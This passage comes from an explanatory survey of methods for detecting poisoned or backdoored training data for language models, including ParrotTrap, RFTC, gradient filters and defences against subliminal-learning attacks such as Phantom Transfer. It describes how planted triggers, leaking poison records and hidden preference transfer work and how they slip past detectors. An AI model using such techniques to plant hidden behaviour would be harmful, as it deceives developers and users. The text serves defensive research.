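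Ordinary deduplication would almost certainly miss these paragraphs. Two 32-word samples built around the same seven-word fragment share only five of their 55 distinct three-word shingles, a Jaccard similarity of 0.09. A filter for unusually unpredictable text didn't help either, because the paragraphs read as ordinary prose.

ParrotTrap, the paper's defence, scores each text by the runs of words (n-grams) it shares with other texts. The score is the largest x for which at least x of the text's n-grams each appear in at least x other texts, much as a researcher's h-index is calculated from papers and citations. Suppose an attacker plants the fragment "the ferry left before the fog lifted" in six paragraphs about unrelated subjects. The fragment contains five three-word runs, and each appears in the five other paragraphs, so every planted paragraph scores at least 5. An honest paragraph might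 score 2 because it contains "one of the", which appears in 40 other texts, and "at the end", which appears in 12, while none of its other runs appears in more than one.

For fragments of five to seven words, which made the stronger attacks, ParrotTrap could remove over 85% of the poison while removing under 20% of the clean samples. It did worse on shorter fragments, as one would expect from the scoring rule, because a three-word fragment contains only one three-word run and can hardly raise a paragraph's score.

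These rates are too poor for an alarm. With 800 poison samples among 40,000 clean ones, removing 85% and 20% would discard 680 poison samples and 8,000 clean ones, so only about one discarded text in 13 would be poison. As a filter, the method might be acceptable for a developer with data to spare, since models trained on the filtered data wrote about as well as before. However, 120 poison samples would remain, and the researchers report how much poison they removed but not how well the attack worked afterwards.

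The paper acknowledges that ParrotTrap can take a lot of compute, that there is no reliable way yet to choose its threshold, and that all the samples were 32 words long. Length probably matters a great deal, because a 1,000-word page has far more common phrases than a 32-word sample and would score higher even if it were legitimate. The method also needs several shared runs per text, so it would miss the documents that Souly and colleagues planted, which share only a trigger.

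### The same sentence in many responses

In fine-tuning data, a backdoor often adds the same sentence to many responses while the prompts vary. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models*, built a detector for this case, called RFTC. It works in four steps:

1. Give each prompt to a small, separate reference model and record its response.
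2. Split the response in the training data into sentences, and measure how many of each sentence's two-word runs also occur in the reference response. If the share for any sentence is below 10%, mark the record as suspicious.
3. Represent each suspicious response by its word counts, giving more weight to rare words, and sort the responses into clusters.
4. Treat the cluster whose members differ most from each other as honest, and discard the others.

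The reference model makes the clustering easier by removing most clean records first. In a translation set with 1% poison, it marked nearly all the poison as suspicious but only about 15% of the clean records, so poison made up about 6% of the records left to cluster.

Chen and colleagues tested RFTC on two sets of Chinese-English translations (IWSLT2017 and WMT18) and on CoQA, a set of questions about short passages. The triggers were rare words, combinations of interjections, and a particular sentence structure. The planted responses contained an out-of-place sentence such as "Get out of my way!" In the main tests, RFTC found between 95.9% and 99.8% of the poison and flagged no clean records. Filtering reduced the backdoors' success rate from between 80% and 99% to zero.

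RFTC did less well in two other tests. When the researchers poisoned 1% of a 10,000-record sample, it found only 65.4% of the records with rare-word triggers, although it still found about 99% of those with the other two kinds. On unpoisoned data, it discarded 0.04% of the WMT18 records, 4.74% of IWSLT2017 and 9.42% of CoQA, because its last step always discards every cluster except one.

RFTC also works only on tasks where two competent models give similar responses. That is a reasonable assumption for translation, but good responses to "write me a poem" may share almost no words, and Chen and colleagues list open-ended tasks as a limitation. They didn't compare RFTC with counting repeated sentences, which might have worked nearly as well, since 200 copies of one insult among 10,000 translations would be easy to detect.

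### A test on crowdsourced maths problems

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) tested whether existing detectors could find poison submitted by a volunteer. The attacker wants the finished model to reveal questions that other volunteers contributed, and submits requests for a question on some topic, each with a real question as the response. With 50 such records, a 14-billion-parameter model revealed 8.84% of other volunteers' questions almost word for word, up from 2.38%.

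The researchers mixed 100 poison records with 5,040 benign ones from a collection of maths problems. They ran three anomaly detectors, which learn what normal text looks like and flag text that doesn't fit, and a language model that judged each record's quality and safety. In the table, precision is the share of flagged records that were poison, and recall is the share of poison records that the detector flagged.

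| Detector | Text examined | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVDD | prompts | 0 | 0 |
| CVDD | responses | 0.369 | 0.388 |
| CVDD | both | 0.136 | 0.143 |
| DATE | prompts | 0.020 | 0.400 |
| DATE | responses, or both | 0 | 0 |
| SIK | responses | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| SIK | prompts, or both | 0 | 0 |
| Language-model judge | both | 0.017 | 0.041 |

Poison made up 1.9% of the records, so picking records at random would give a precision of about 0.019. Only CVDD did clearly better than that, and it still missed most of the poison.

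The poison was nevertheless very repetitive. The attacker used five topics with 20 questions each, and the requests all followed one template. As described, the 100 poison prompts would therefore consist of just five different texts, each repeated 20 times. Furukawa and Oprea removed duplicate texts before running the anomaly detectors, which would have left only those five prompts and erased the most obvious sign of the attack. (DATE's recall of 0.400 on prompts would then mean that it found two of the five.)

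Counting repeated prompts would probably have exposed all 100 records in seconds, provided that the maths problems rarely repeat. The attacker also submits each question as an ordinary record with its solution, so a second clue is the same text appearing once as a response and once as a prompt. In a variant of the attack, the requests also specify one of seven or eight opening words for each topic. This would make exact counting less effective, but a near-duplicate search should still link the requests. That is a prediction, because the study included no such search. Its results show that detectors of unusual text can miss ordinary-looking poison, but provide little evidence on whether comparing the texts with each other would also fail.

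### A shared effect with no shared wording

Some poisoned data contains no suspicious content. In *subliminal learning*, a model trained on another model's output picks up one of that model's traits, such as a fondness for owls, even though the output never mentions it. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) turns this into an attack that still works after the whole dataset has been rewritten.

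Researchers told a "teacher" model to love a target, such as the United Kingdom, and to answer 52,000 general-purpose prompts concisely. They then deleted every response that mentioned the target or seemed favourable to it. The remaining data looked harmless and seemed to teach only brevity. For example, when asked what an API is, the teacher answered "A software intermediary." Yet models trained on this data tended to name the target when asked about their favourites. The effect also transferred between models from different companies, which mostly did not happen with earlier subliminal learning. In one set of tests on three further models with two targets, success rates ranged from 6% to 96%, compared with 0% after training on clean data.

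The researchers tried eleven defences on the data, and none consistently stopped the attack. One was a control that removed a random tenth of the records. Another had GPT-5.1-mini rewrite every response. In one of the teacher's responses, it changed the British term "bin liners" to "trash bags", but models trained on the rewritten data still developed the preference. Four defences looked for outliers or clusters among embeddings. Another used a classifier trained on examples of the poison, which distinguished clean data and four kinds of poison with only about 30% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing.

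*You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (2026) found that a teacher model's preference for an animal passed to a student through paraphrases, even when the sentences disparaged that animal. The teacher had paraphrased each of 1,000 sentences many times. A near-duplicate search could group these paraphrases by meaning, but it would group paraphrases from a teacher without that preference in the same way, so the groups wouldn't reveal the preference.

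This kind of poison suits someone who publishes a whole dataset better than someone who slips texts into a large one. Draganov and colleagues poisoned every record in their main tests. When they mixed in clean data, the effect depended on the poison's share of the total, and 2,000 poison records among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Adding clean data may not always help, however. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which transmission almost disappeared when a quarter of the data came from an unbiased teacher, but in its own experiments with triggers, adding clean data to a fixed set of poison sometimes made the effect stronger.

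Detecting such poison may require examining the whole dataset. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) describes SALVE, a method that searches for a readable prompt capturing a dataset's hidden influence. In the standard setting, SALVE reliably found prompts that named the teacher's trait, and it also worked on mixtures of poisoned and unrelated data. It can therefore help reveal that a dataset is poisoned, but it doesn't identify which records to remove. Data attribution could in principle identify them, since it estimates how much each training example contributed to a behaviour, but *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) concludes that it does not do so reliably.

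The trained model may be easier to examine than the data. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports passing on a preference for tigers through paraphrased data and traces the effect to a single direction in the model's internal activity. Draganov and colleagues' audits of trained models sometimes revealed that an attack had occurred, but they worked less well when the preference appeared only after a trigger. Such audits can be run only after the developer has paid for the training.

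### Filtering by gradients

A defender can also examine each record's gradient, which describes how training on that record would adjust the model's parameters. *GradSentry* (2026) filters fine-tuning data by the spectral entropy of these gradients, a measure of how evenly each adjustment is spread over its components. It scores each record separately, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of records, not the number of pairs. But computing a gradient for every record takes about as much computation as one pass of training, so this approach is more practical for fine-tuning sets than for web-scale data.

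Published results for this kind of filter vary. Chen and colleagues compared RFTC with GraCeFul, an earlier method that clusters records by their gradients. GraCeFul found 34% to 100% of the poison, depending on the dataset and trigger. It wrongly flagged 2% to 4% of the clean translations and 17% to 21% of the clean questions and answers. Two methods that use a code model's internal activity also produced many false positives in tests by Schuster and colleagues, which Aghakhani and colleagues cite.

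### Attackers who know the detector

None of the tests of RETSim, ParrotTrap or RFTC involved an attacker trying to defeat the method being tested. The spammers in the RETSim test were trying to get past email filters in general. *PoisonedParrot* predicts that fragments with the same meaning but different words would get past ParrotTrap, but does not test this. It does test scattered words from the target instead of unbroken fragments, and finds the attack much less effective, so evading ParrotTrap may make an attack somewhat less successful.

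Chen and colleagues leave more subtle attacks on RFTC to future work. They did find that RFTC's first stage worked as well as before when someone else had already poisoned the reference model, provided that the planted sentence was different. An attacker who varied the planted sentence would probably weaken the clustering, since RFTC expects poisoned responses to resemble each other.

*Phantom Transfer* comes closest to testing a detector against an informed attacker. The defender's judge was GPT-5.1-mini, the same model the attacker had already used to remove revealing records from the data. The judge failed to stop the attack even after the researchers told it the target and the method. The closest equivalent for near-duplicate filters is the code poison that Rubel and colleagues rebuilt to avoid near-copies, but they never ran a filter on it.
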